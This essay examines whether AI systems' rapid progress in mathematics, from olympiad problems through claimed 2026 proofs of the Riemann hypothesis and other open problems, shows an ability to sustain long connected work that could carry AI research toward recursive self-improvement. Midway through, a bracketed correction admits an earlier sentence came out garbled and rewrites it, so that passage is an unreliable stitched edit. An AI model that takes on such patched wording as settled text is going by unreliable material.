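# Long-Horizon Work by AI Systems and Its Bearing on Recursive Self-Improvement

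## The argument from harder math to self-improving AI

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help build still better ones. The loop depends on AI research automation, in which AI systems do some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. Much of that work is long-horizon, meaning that it takes many steps and later steps rely on what earlier ones found or built. For example, a researcher writes code to test an idea, runs an experiment, works out why it failed and tries again, sometimes for months. Since 2025, some AI researchers have taken AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a sign that AI systems can sustain longer and longer work of this kind. If so, the systems may soon carry out AI research and speed up their own development.

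Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, made the clearest early version of the argument in July 2025. Wei's team had just tested an experimental language model on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for high-school students. The model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours each, without tools or internet access, and solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. In the announcement, Wei listed the successive tests that researchers had used to measure AI in mathematics and, for each test, gave the time a very good human solver needs for a single problem.

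| Test | Kind of problem | Human time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | about 0.1 minute |
| MATH | High-school competition problems | about 1 minute |
| AIME | A US invitational contest with short numeric answers | about 10 minutes |
| IMO | Olympiad problems that call for a full written proof | about 100 minutes |

Each solving time is ten times the one above it. The figures are round, but they roughly match the contest rules. AIME contestants get three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes per problem, and IMO contestants get an average of 90 minutes per problem. In *Scientific American*'s "Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?" (2025), an interviewer asked Wei how a math medal could lead to human-level AI, and Wei answered with these solving times. As AI improves, it can handle longer tasks, and this is easy to see in mathematics.

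In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei also estimated that research mathematics takes about 1,500 hours per problem, a thousand times the IMO figure. Wei ranked the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions that have absorbed whole lifetimes of work, as harder still, and thought AI was very far from solving them. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Willison (2025) quoted the same month, made a similar comparison and named some likely obstacles to autonomous research: long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that sixteen months later the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize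 problems, with Alpöge guiding the early part of the work.

By then the ladder had also become a general measure of AI ability. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, calls it "AGI time", after artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. In OpenAI's April 2026 podcast episode *What happens now that AI is good at math?*, Bubeck explained that it measures how long an AI can imitate a person's thinking, whether for seconds, minutes, hours or days. Bubeck said that models had gone from seconds to days in about four years and now stood at "days slash one week". Extending the trend, Bubeck expected that within one year AI systems would be able to think for weeks, and within two years they would be able to think for years, while conceding that probably nobody knew exactly how to build such systems.

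The trend matters to Bubeck because OpenAI plans to build an "automated researcher" that can work independently for longer. At present, he said, a mathematician works with ChatGPT as a professor works with a student, who goes away with a problem, comes back and gets corrected. Real breakthroughs need longer stretches of independent work. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that models "capable of working indefinitely in a coherent way" were getting close. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the schedule. In September 2026, the company announced that it had reached its first goal, a "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build the automated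 researcher by March 2028 and treats both systems as progress toward recursive self-improvement.

### The four steps

Nobody quoted so far lays the whole argument out in order. Put together from its parts, it runs like this:

1. AI systems solve problems that take people longer and longer.
2. So AI systems can sustain longer and longer pieces of connected work.
3. This ability carries over to AI research, and AI systems take over more of it.
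4. Automated research speeds up AI progress, and the speed-up compounds, because better systems do better research.

The steps are separate claims. Someone can accept that AI has solved very hard problems and still doubt that it can run a six-month project, or accept both claims and doubt that progress in research speeds up further research.

The main evidence for step 1 is which math problems AI has solved, how long people had worked on them, and how much help a person gave. Timed tests on other kinds of work add to this evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, summarizes such tests in a figure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as how long humans take on tasks that METR estimates an AI will complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. However, in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a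 long time*, Litt doubts that human solving time is a good way to think about difficulty, and notes that professional mathematicians would often take longer on an olympiad problem than the best students do.

The argument moves from harder problems to longer work (step 2) on the grounds that, as Bubeck points out, a single mistake in a chain of reasoning invalidates everything after it. To finish a long proof, a model must therefore either make very few mistakes or notice and repair them, and the same is true of any long project. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the time horizon, offers some support for this from outside mathematics. It attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

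But a project of several months requires memory in a way that a proof done in one sitting does not. Ernest Ryu, a mathematician who appeared on the podcast with Bubeck, attributed the limit to the context window, the amount of text that a model can take into account at once. Ryu put it at roughly 50 pages of a math paper, and many math papers are longer than that, even without the thinking behind them. He proposes a solution from programming. An agent is a language model that acts in a loop, using tools and reading the results. The software around it, the harness, provides those tools, stores its notes and manages its context. OpenAI's coding agent Codex can work for a long time on a body of code far larger than its context window, because the code serves as a store of past work and Codex periodically compresses its own conversation. Ryu expects mathematical notes to serve the same purpose.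 So the evidence for step 2 has to come from long runs, both in controlled experiments on how errors build up and in large software projects that agents have carried out.

Most of the disagreement is about step 3, whether the ability carries over to AI research. Much of the recent progress in math and coding comes from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which rewards a model when an automatic test confirms its answer. This method is well suited to problems with numeric answers and code with tests, but not to choosing a new research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the gap between these two kinds of task as the central open question.

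OpenAI's olympiad team thought it had started to close that gap. Olympiad proofs run to several pages and can't be checked against an answer key, so three former medalists had to grade each one by hand. Sheryl Hsu, a member of the team, told Scientific American that the company was now applying the ability to grade such outputs, among other things, beyond math. But a proof is still either right or wrong, experts soon agree which, and one can in principle rewrite any proof in a formal language for a computer to check. Success with proofs is therefore rather weak evidence about work where experts disagree for years.

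Pachocki is more confident. In The Transcript Desk's interview transcript, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki describes a "definite transfer" from mathematical reasoning to AI research and notes that many of OpenAI's best researchers trained as mathematicians. But people bring much besides mathematics to the job, and models may not. Pachocki also argues that a problem that takes a year is open-ended on its first day even if it is perfectly well specified, which seems a stronger point.

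[Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "Pachocki's other point is stronger: a problem that takes a year is open-ended on its first day, even if it is perfectly well specified."]

The solver of such a problem knows what final success looks like but has no test for whether today's work was any good. Long tasks therefore share a difficulty with tasks that are hard to check. A system that learned to judge partial progress on a year-long proof would have learned a skill that AI research needs. A system that worked only on short problems with quick answers might not learn this skill.

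Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time writer on the dangers of advanced AI, reached the same conclusion without relying on length. In a comment on the Riemann proof, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he argued that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, and that this includes making AI better at making AI. Some parts of AI research can plainly be tested this way, such as making a program run faster, but the argument depends on how much of the rest can be. AI skills also may not spread evenly. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in math contests and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter in operating a computer by sight, although these were growing at similar rates. Evidence on step 3 includes data from inside AI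 companies and tests in which experts grade research judgement.

Company data also bear on step 4, since they can show whether research has sped up. Growth models address whether the speed-up compounds. Suppose AI doubles the speed of research, so that a year's worth of progress takes six months. If the speed then stays constant, the next year's worth also takes six months. If each year's worth of progress doubles the speed again, the next takes three months and the one after that six weeks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. OpenAI notes, however, that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck, and that computing power also limits progress.

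Full automation is a much higher threshold than a doubling. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, place it roughly at the point where a company would choose its AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI.

### What makes a task long

METR counts work as a single task only if it is a coherent unit that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour math problems are therefore a thousand one-hour tasks rather than one long task, because a thousand people could each take one. Debugging a complex system can be one long task, because each fix reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

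The same criterion applies to the mathematical record. Bubeck counts more than ten new AI solutions to problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. Impressive as they are, these are separate tasks rather than one task ten times as long. The criterion also applies within a single problem. Noam Brown, the third member of the olympiad team, told Sequoia Capital that the system used parallel computation as well as long thinking. A system that tries a hundred approaches in parallel does a hundred times as much work, but no single line of thought gets longer.

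Even for a single unit of work, "long" can refer to three quantities:

- human working time, the hours that a skilled person would need;
- running time, the hours that the AI spends;
- the number of dependent steps, each of which relies on earlier ones.

Wei's ladder and METR's time horizon both measure tasks by how long they take people, which in conversation is easily confused with how long a model runs. The host of the Sequoia podcast introduced Wei's figures as the time for which models could "reason and concentrate", although Wei had given them as times for top human solvers. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, in large part because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go where a person would write, test and rewrite it. An eight-hour time horizon therefore does not mean that an agent can work for eight hours.

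Total running time can also grow without any task getting longer. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, but that figure combines the time of many agents, often running at once. The length of a single run does affect the pace of research. Brown observed that if a model thinks for 1,500 hours, testing it also takes 1,500 hours.

The argument is about the number of dependent steps, which neither clock measures directly. A mathematician may spend the same month of working time looking for one short idea or working through a thousand routine deductions.

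Ryu had spent more than 40 hours on a 42-year-old question about an optimization algorithm without solving it, and guessed that solving it might have taken a month without AI. With ChatGPT, it took 12 hours over three evenings. Ryu corrected the model's mistakes during those hours and steered it toward approaches that seemed new, so neither the month nor the 12 hours measures how long a chain of reasoning the model could have sustained alone.

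## What AI has solved in mathematics and how the work was done

Between July 2025 and December 2026, AI systems went from olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question in mathematics. Most of the progress came late in that period. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old conjecture by Erdős about points in the plane. OpenAI released 706 results at once in October, and Williams notes that the Riemann proof came exactly six months after the unit distance result.

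The systems worked in very different ways. OpenAI's Astra model found ten proofs for an average of about $200 each, while the Riemann proof took Claude and an expert mathematician nearly six weeks. Companies publish more about their results than about the work that produced them, so the figures for time, computing and failed attempts are incomplete.

### Aletheia, an agent that checks its own proofs

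Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think also solved five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad. Its developers then tried to extend this from contest problems to research by letting the model think more. Deep Think explores several ideas in parallel, which makes it easy to use more computing power on a problem. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that with more computing power, accuracy on olympiad-style problems rose a lot before levelling off. On PhD-level exercises, it levelled off at a much lower level. The mathematicians who assessed the model found that mistakes and made-up facts held it back on longer arguments. The team concluded that more thinking would not be enough.

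It built an agent instead. Aletheia has three parts, all of which call the same kind of underlying model:

1. A generator writes a solution.
2. A verifier reads the solution and looks for flaws.
3. A reviser corrects the flaws, and the verifier reads the new version.

The loop ends when the verifier approves a solution or when the number of attempts reaches a preset limit.

Feng and colleagues found that the model often recognized a flaw it had earlier missed when it saw the finished solution without the thinking that had led to it. They offer two possible reasons. Training may encourage a model to bluff when it doesn't know the answer, or a long train of thought may make a wrong conclusion seem better supported than it is.

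Aletheia scored 95.1% on 30 hard olympiad-style problems, while the version of Deep Think that had won the medal scored 65.7%. It answered fewer than 60% of the PhD-level exercises, and over 82% of those answers were right. The team considers it a strength that Aletheia sometimes returns no answer, because mathematicians who work with it waste less time on bad proofs. Training Aletheia to use web search mostly stopped it from inventing papers, but it still sometimes cited a real paper for a theorem that the paper does not contain.

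Aletheia's most independent research was on eigenweights, a family of constants in arithmetic geometry. Feng and two other mathematicians had calculated some of them but had no general formula. Aletheia found one without human intervention, using methods from algebraic combinatorics, a field the three did not know well. A human wrote the final paper, on the principle that only people can take responsibility for its contents.

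The team also ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that an online database listed as open. It solved four autonomously, most of them fairly elementary. The team left out another solution because the problem, which Erdős posed in 1980, was almost identical to one on a 2012 exam for the Chinese olympiad team. So a problem can stay open for decades simply because few people have tried it. Feng and colleagues did not class any of Aletheia's results as a major advance.

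### A counterexample and ten proofs

The next results were harder to dismiss this way. A polynomial map takes the coordinates of a point and computes new ones using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never flattens space, so it is reversible near every point. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that the whole map is then reversible.

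On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that the conjecture is false. Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, had found a map whose determinant is −2 everywhere but which sends three different points to the same point. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem to Alpöge. A computer check was complete by the next morning. Checking a counterexample like this takes only a calculation, so the difficulty lay in finding it. Roytburg does not report how long the search ran, how many attempts it took or how much computing it used.

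OpenAI gave a cost for its own results. On August 1 it published ten of them, all on problems that had been open for at least a decade. They include new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and the first example of a non-sofic group, an algebraic object that finite permutations cannot approximate. An internal version of Astra, which was then OpenAI's next major model, found the solutions. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens needed to find all ten would have cost about $2,000 at the prices it charged for Sol, its existing model. (Tokens are the fragments of words in which a language model reads and writes.)

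That figure covers only the search for solutions. People then worked with Astra to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and Astra translated each argument into a form that a computer could check. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that the manuscripts total 249 pages, which is about 25 pages per result.

The ten results also leave out failed attempts. Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote that the company had tried other major problems without success, including Millennium Prize problems, though it had not spent much on any one of them. Brown did not say how many problems the company had tried, so nobody outside it can calculate a success rate.

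Some of the proofs also built on substantial earlier work. The computer scientist Henry Yuen had spent a couple of years of graduate school on one of the ten problems, which concerns games between two players who share quantum particles. The question is how fast the players' chance of winning every round falls as they play more rounds at once. In 2016 Yuen proved that it falls at least at a polynomial rate, but left open whether the fall is exponential. Astra proved that it is. Yuen wrote that Astra's proof begins where the 2016 paper stopped and overcomes the limits of that paper's strategy with techniques that specialists in neighboring fields probably know. A month earlier, Yuen had given the same question to GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, which made little progress.

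Alpöge tested whether the results depended on Astra being a better model or on OpenAI having posed the problems to an AI. He gave the same ten problems to Claude Fable, with a generic prompt, no internet access and no human help, and within 24 hours Fable had solved five of them, including Yuen's. The two models found essentially the same argument for only one of the five, a question about the volume of convex bodies, which makes it unlikely that Fable was repeating leaked proofs. At least half of the results were therefore within reach of a model that already existed. But Alpöge knew that an AI could solve every problem on the list, which OpenAI did not know when it started.

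### A new bound after 650 failed ideas

Anthropic published a much fuller record of a result from the same month. The result concerns the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all of the function's zeros, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single vertical line in the complex plane. Mathematicians had not proved this, but over the decades they had shown that at least 41.6% of those zeros lie on the line. An unreleased research version of Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%.

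Anthropic says the work began when Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself and left the mathematical choices to the model. In the first session, Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. Sumner asked it to try again, and in the second session Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of the model that each took on part of the work. They ran 2,400 shell commands, wrote hundreds of short programs and tested ideas numerically against known zeros. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going". Anthropic thinks these messages helped, since Claude had at first doubted that it could make meaningful progress.

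The two sessions produced 31 million tokens of output, roughly 20 million words, for a paper of about 35 pages. Much of the work was checking. Subagents refereed one another's arguments, looked for counterexamples, downloaded 54 papers to see whether the result was already known, and proved the result again from scratch.

The proof combines several existing lines of research. In one of them, Aryan and then Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh had recently made a set of techniques from the 1970s work without assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Claude combined this work with a paper Bombieri published in 2000. It set up a space of functions in which zeros on the critical line count as positive and zeros off it count as negative, and applied an inequality to the whole space at once. Alpöge and Ralph Furman, another mathematician at Anthropic, checked the argument, and two outside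 experts examined the paper.

The bound was a by-product of a failed attempt. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called it significant progress on a related problem that brought the hypothesis no closer to being resolved. Anthropic didn't expect the technique to lead to a full proof either.

The first Millennium Prize problem that AI solved was the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow in three dimensions always have smooth solutions. OpenAI solved it in September. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, reports that the agents ran for 88 hours and stresses how much human research came before. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were then working on a rival solution that built on a research program started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Both projects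 relied heavily on Lean (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026).

### How Lean keeps a long proof free of errors

Lean is a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or from something already accepted.

AI was weak at long proofs when it had no such checker. Two days after the Jacobian result, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading advocate of Lean, told Roytburg that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof. Such a proof needs hundreds of steps, and language models tend to fill gaps in the argument with text that only sounds plausible.

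Part of the reason is that small error rates add up over a long argument. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right, and errors are independent, a 1,000-step argument has only a 37% chance of being entirely right. In Lean, the kernel rejects a wrong step and the author tries again, so the mistake takes up time but never gets into the finished proof.

Lean also lets an author build a proof in pieces. Suppose a theorem follows from two lemmas. An agent can first state the lemmas, put the placeholder "sorry" where each of their proofs should go, and confirm that the theorem follows from them. Other agents can then prove the lemmas separately. They don't need to read each other's work, because the rest of the proof relies only on each lemma's statement, even if the lemma's own proof runs to thousands of lines. If an agent fails to prove one lemma, the rest of the work is still valid. At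 the end, Lean can list every assumption the theorem depends on, including any "sorry" left in the proofs it uses. The proofs of Astra's ten results contained no such placeholders.

A model with a limited context window doesn't have to keep a million lines in view or trust its notes about them, because Lean's kernel has already accepted them. But Lean doesn't help choose which lemmas to prove, so an agent can fill a library with correct but useless ones. The kernel also can't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend, so people still have to read the statement and the definitions it uses.

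*A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a September 2026 project in which Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days with limited human guidance. Mathematicians had expected the job to take years. The project shows how much agents can do when they have an existing proof to work from, which they did not have for the Riemann hypothesis.

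### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's proof is based on a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler, related problem. That problem reduces to counting the points on a curve over a finite number system. Stepanov's method constructs a polynomial that equals zero to a high order at every one of those points, in the way that x³ vanishes to a higher order at zero than x does. A polynomial of a given degree can have only so many zeros when each is counted as many times as its order, so a higher order allows fewer points.

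The prime numbers offer no obvious counterpart to the order of a zero, because finding one would be like differentiating whole numbers. Alpöge explains how he and Claude got around this in the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length. Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas that worked together in a toy version of the problem, and he guided the work to the full-scale situation that resembled it. The toy version suggested imitating the order of a zero with a chain of theta lifts, a standard way of carrying highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Each link would stand in for one more order of vanishing. Claude proposed using about √X links for a sum over primes up to X. Alpöge describes this as one of dozens of steps that left him in awe, and writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

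By his own account, Alpöge supplied the overall direction and Claude much of the rest, including some of the key ideas. He admits to little mastery of the advanced theory of symmetric functions that the later stages needed. Still, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* observes that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required its human guide's expertise. A rerun without an expert, like the one Alpöge did with Astra's problems, would show how much the guidance mattered.

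The timeline in the announcement runs from October 6 to November 16, 2026. It begins with a result that OpenAI had just released, so the work also drew on a rival company's AI. Alpöge does not say how many tokens or agents were used, or what the work cost.

Alpöge published the proof on November 20 as an archive of Lean code, without a paper. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that the archive has about 17 million lines, no comments and some 819,000 theorems and lemmas. An English version had grown past 250,000 pages, and its first theorem began by explaining that a number other than ½ must be either larger or smaller than ½. Alpöge decided against posting the English version.

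At this scale, only a computer could have checked the proof. Even if each lemma had just a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that all 819,000 were right would be about 44%. Volunteers therefore spent the next day running the code through a series of tests. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof on four grounds:

- **The statement is right.** It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it.
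- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people built it without errors and got the same result.
- **It proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's final theorem with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
- **The proof is valid.** Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several other checkers that different people had written in different programming languages.

The last test guards against a bug in Lean itself, since a false proof would pass only if every checker had a flaw that let it through. Two of the checkers have also been mathematically proven never to accept a false proof.

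The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check at the University of Waterloo. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independent kernel checked the 1,484,729 declarations they rest on and found no errors. The results include the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which govern how primes are distributed among sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

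Most of the 17 million lines turned out to be unnecessary. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a proof of exactly the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length, along with a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein's team checked the short edition the next day, and all six kernels it used accepted the proof. The first version's length was therefore due more to how Claude wrote the proof than to how much argument the theorem needs.

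Maier wrote on November 23 that nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the proof from end to end. Rubinstein has been writing a guide in the style of ordinary number theory, with help from three AI systems. The November 22 draft is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements in classical terms, but does not yet prove any of them outright. On December 1, hundreds of mathematicians attended a talk on the proof by the number theorist Jack Thorne in Cambridge, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

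The choice of problem makes this result more informative than the earlier ones. Companies had mostly announced whichever problems their models happened to solve, and those may have been unusually easy for AI. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. Few expected a proof so soon. A week before the announcement, the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was still around 2035, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about 2050.

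### The Cohen–Lenstra conjecture

Less than two weeks later, Google DeepMind proved one case of a well-known conjecture in number theory. Whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. When the square root of −5 is added to the whole numbers, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks down further. A system's class group measures how badly unique factorization fails there.

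In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted what class groups look like on average. One prediction concerns imaginary quadratic fields, the number systems formed by adding the square root of a negative number to the rational numbers. In the class group of any one such field, the number of elements whose fifth power is the identity is 1, 5, 25 or some higher power of 5. Cohen and Lenstra predicted that this number averages exactly 2 across these fields.

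Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had proved the corresponding result for the prime 3 in 1971. For 5, mathematicians could not even show that the average was finite. For the average to be finite, the total number of such elements in fields up to size X must grow no faster than X. The Chinese-language account, 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), reports that the best bound, which Kannan Soundararajan found in 2000, grew slightly faster than X to the power 5/4, and that nobody had improved on it in 26 years.

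DeepMind's proof takes up a 191-page paper. A 70-page companion paper deals with the prime 3 and shows that a positive proportion of quadratic fields have a class group whose size is divisible by 3. Two multi-agent systems running on an internal version of Gemini 4, Cogentic and Aletheia2, did the work, and Cogentic also translated the main theorems of both papers into Lean. The only human collaborator was Carlo Pagano, a mathematician at Concordia University who had also worked on the original Aletheia. *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) credits the arguments themselves to Cogentic. Press coverage gives little detail about how long the agents ran or how Pagano guided them.

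The table lists each result with the history of human work on the problem and what the AI and people each contributed.

| Problem | Human history | AI effort | Human part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenweights (Aletheia, early 2026) | Three mathematicians had calculated some cases | Repeated rounds of writing, checking and revising | Posed the problem and wrote the final paper |
| Jacobian conjecture (Claude Fable, July 2026) | Open since 1939 | Running time and tokens undisclosed | Mathew suggested the problem and Alpöge gave it to Claude |
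| Ten problems (Astra, August 2026) | Each open for at least ten years | About $2,000 of tokens for all ten; number of failed problems undisclosed | Chose the problems and prepared the manuscripts with Astra |
| Share of zeta zeros on the line (Claude, August 2026) | Raised to 41.6% over decades | 31 million tokens; 650 failed ideas, then about 60 subagents for a day and a half | A non-mathematician set the task and sent encouragement; experts checked the result |
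| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI, September 2026) | A Millennium Prize problem, with an active human research program | 88 hours | Earlier research on which the agents built |
| Riemann hypothesis (Claude, November 2026) | Open since 1859 | Nearly six weeks; 17 million lines of Lean, later 76,000; tokens and number of agents undisclosed | Alpöge chose the approach and guided the early work |
| Cohen–Lenstra for the prime 5 (Gemini 4, December 2026) | Open since 1984, with no progress on the best bound since 2000 | Two multi-agent systems; a 191-page proof | Pagano was the only human collaborator |

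## Whether a harder math problem is a longer piece of work

AI systems now solve problems that defeated people for decades. Step 2 of the argument infers from this that they can sustain longer pieces of connected work. The inference holds only if hard problems are hard because they take many dependent steps. In *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI writes that a hard olympiad problem demands abstraction, creativity and depth, by which he means the number of steps in the solution. Only depth concerns the length of the work. A system might solve harder problems by improving at the other two, or by finding a way to manage without any of the three.

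### The case for step 2

Because one error ruins a proof, a system that begins to finish long proofs must have become better at avoiding or repairing errors. This may have been the ability it lacked, since METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* observes that agents often seem to have the knowledge and skill for each step but to struggle with stringing the steps together.

After the 2025 olympiad, one forecaster put numbers on the connection and showed that METR's trend, which comes mostly from software tasks, would have predicted a gold medal:

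1. OpenAI's model o3 had an 80% time horizon of 20 minutes. Gold required 35 of 42 points, or 83%, so the 80% horizon is the right one to use.
2. o3 had been out for about three months, and the forecaster assumed that companies' internal models run six months ahead of their public ones. That makes nine months of progress.
3. Horizons had recently been doubling about every four months. The forecaster shortened this to three, because answers in math are easier to check, which gives three doublings.
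4. Twenty minutes becomes 40, then 80, then 160. Contestants get an average of 90 minutes per problem, so gold was within reach.

The answer depends heavily on the adjustments. It is 95 minutes, barely enough, with a four-month doubling time, and 49 minutes with a seven-month doubling time, the slow end of the estimates at the time. One reply started from math instead of software and got the opposite result. In May, Gemini Deep Think had scored about 50% on the US olympiad, which has the same format. An 80% horizon is usually about a quarter of a 50% horizon, so the model still needed two doublings, which would take six months, and only two months were left. Someone who already knows the outcome can pick the calculation that fits, though at least one participant in the discussion reported making the forecast in advance.

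METR's comparison of domains, published in July 2025, gives better grounds for applying findings about software to math. It covered nine benchmarks and found a median doubling time of about four months, with a range from 2.5 to 17. Skills in math and software grew at similar rates, but they could still be different abilities, since more computing power and better training improve both. The comparison also found that longer tasks were not always harder for models. Programming-contest problems that took people longer were much harder for models, but a video's length made little difference to whether a model could answer questions about it.

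Even among software tasks, length explains only part of the difficulty. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of similar length, which take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

Models also rank differently in math and software. MathArena, a project that tests models on new contest problems, ran the publicly available ones on the 2025 olympiad, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, well ahead of o3. Yet METR measured a software horizon of 39 minutes for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 92 minutes for o3. If solving harder math problems and finishing longer software tasks took the same ability, o3 should have done better at both. Part of the difference in ranking may come from how well each model used the tools in METR's tests, which a math contest doesn't require.

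### What the 2025 olympiad tested

Wei's ladder gives every olympiad problem the same length, about 100 minutes. Burnham looked at the problems one by one, using difficulty ratings from Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. On Chen's scale, 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal".

| Problem | Rating | What a person has to do | What the AI systems did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Spot one simple reduction | Reached it through paragraphs of algebra |
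| 2 | 20 | Grind through the geometry | The same |
| 3 | 25 | Try the obvious substitutions | The same |
| 4 | 15 | Work through a fair number of cases | The same |
| 5 | 15 | Follow the obvious approach | The same |
| 6 | 50 | Find a surprising construction and prove that none is better | Did not find the right answer |

AI had already solved problems harder than the first five. Deep Think had solved one rated 30 that May, and AlphaProof, a specialized Google system, had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 olympiad. Problem 6 was much harder than either, with a rating of 50 that only two other problems had received since 2000. The contest therefore had almost no problems at the level where new ability would have shown, and Burnham concluded that it provided little evidence about progress.

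That conclusion weakens the medal as evidence that the systems can solve harder problems, but it affects step 2 less. Burnham saw an improvement in reliability. The systems had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap. A long chain of steps requires reliability, so the olympiad was better evidence of longer work than of harder problems, although the proofs were only a few pages long.

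In Problem 1, a person sees at once that removing a line along one side of a triangle leaves a smaller version of the same puzzle, and Chen's solution covers this in one sentence. Burnham thinks the models lacked the spatial intuition to see it and had to calculate instead. So the easiest problem for people required a longer argument from the AI. The number of steps depends on the solver as well as the problem, and human working time can overestimate or underestimate it.

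### Problems that few people had tried

A problem that has been open for 40 years may have received only 40 hours of attention. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Terence Tao says that AI models are very good at searching long lists of problems for the easy ones, a tedious job that people don't want. In 2025 Tao, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University and two mathematicians at Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve, a system that writes programs and gradually improves them, on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known result on 23 and matched it on 36. Gómez-Serrano estimated that an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months, whereas the team took a day or two. But he was estimating work that nobody had done, so the estimate doesn't show that anyone had tried the problems and failed.

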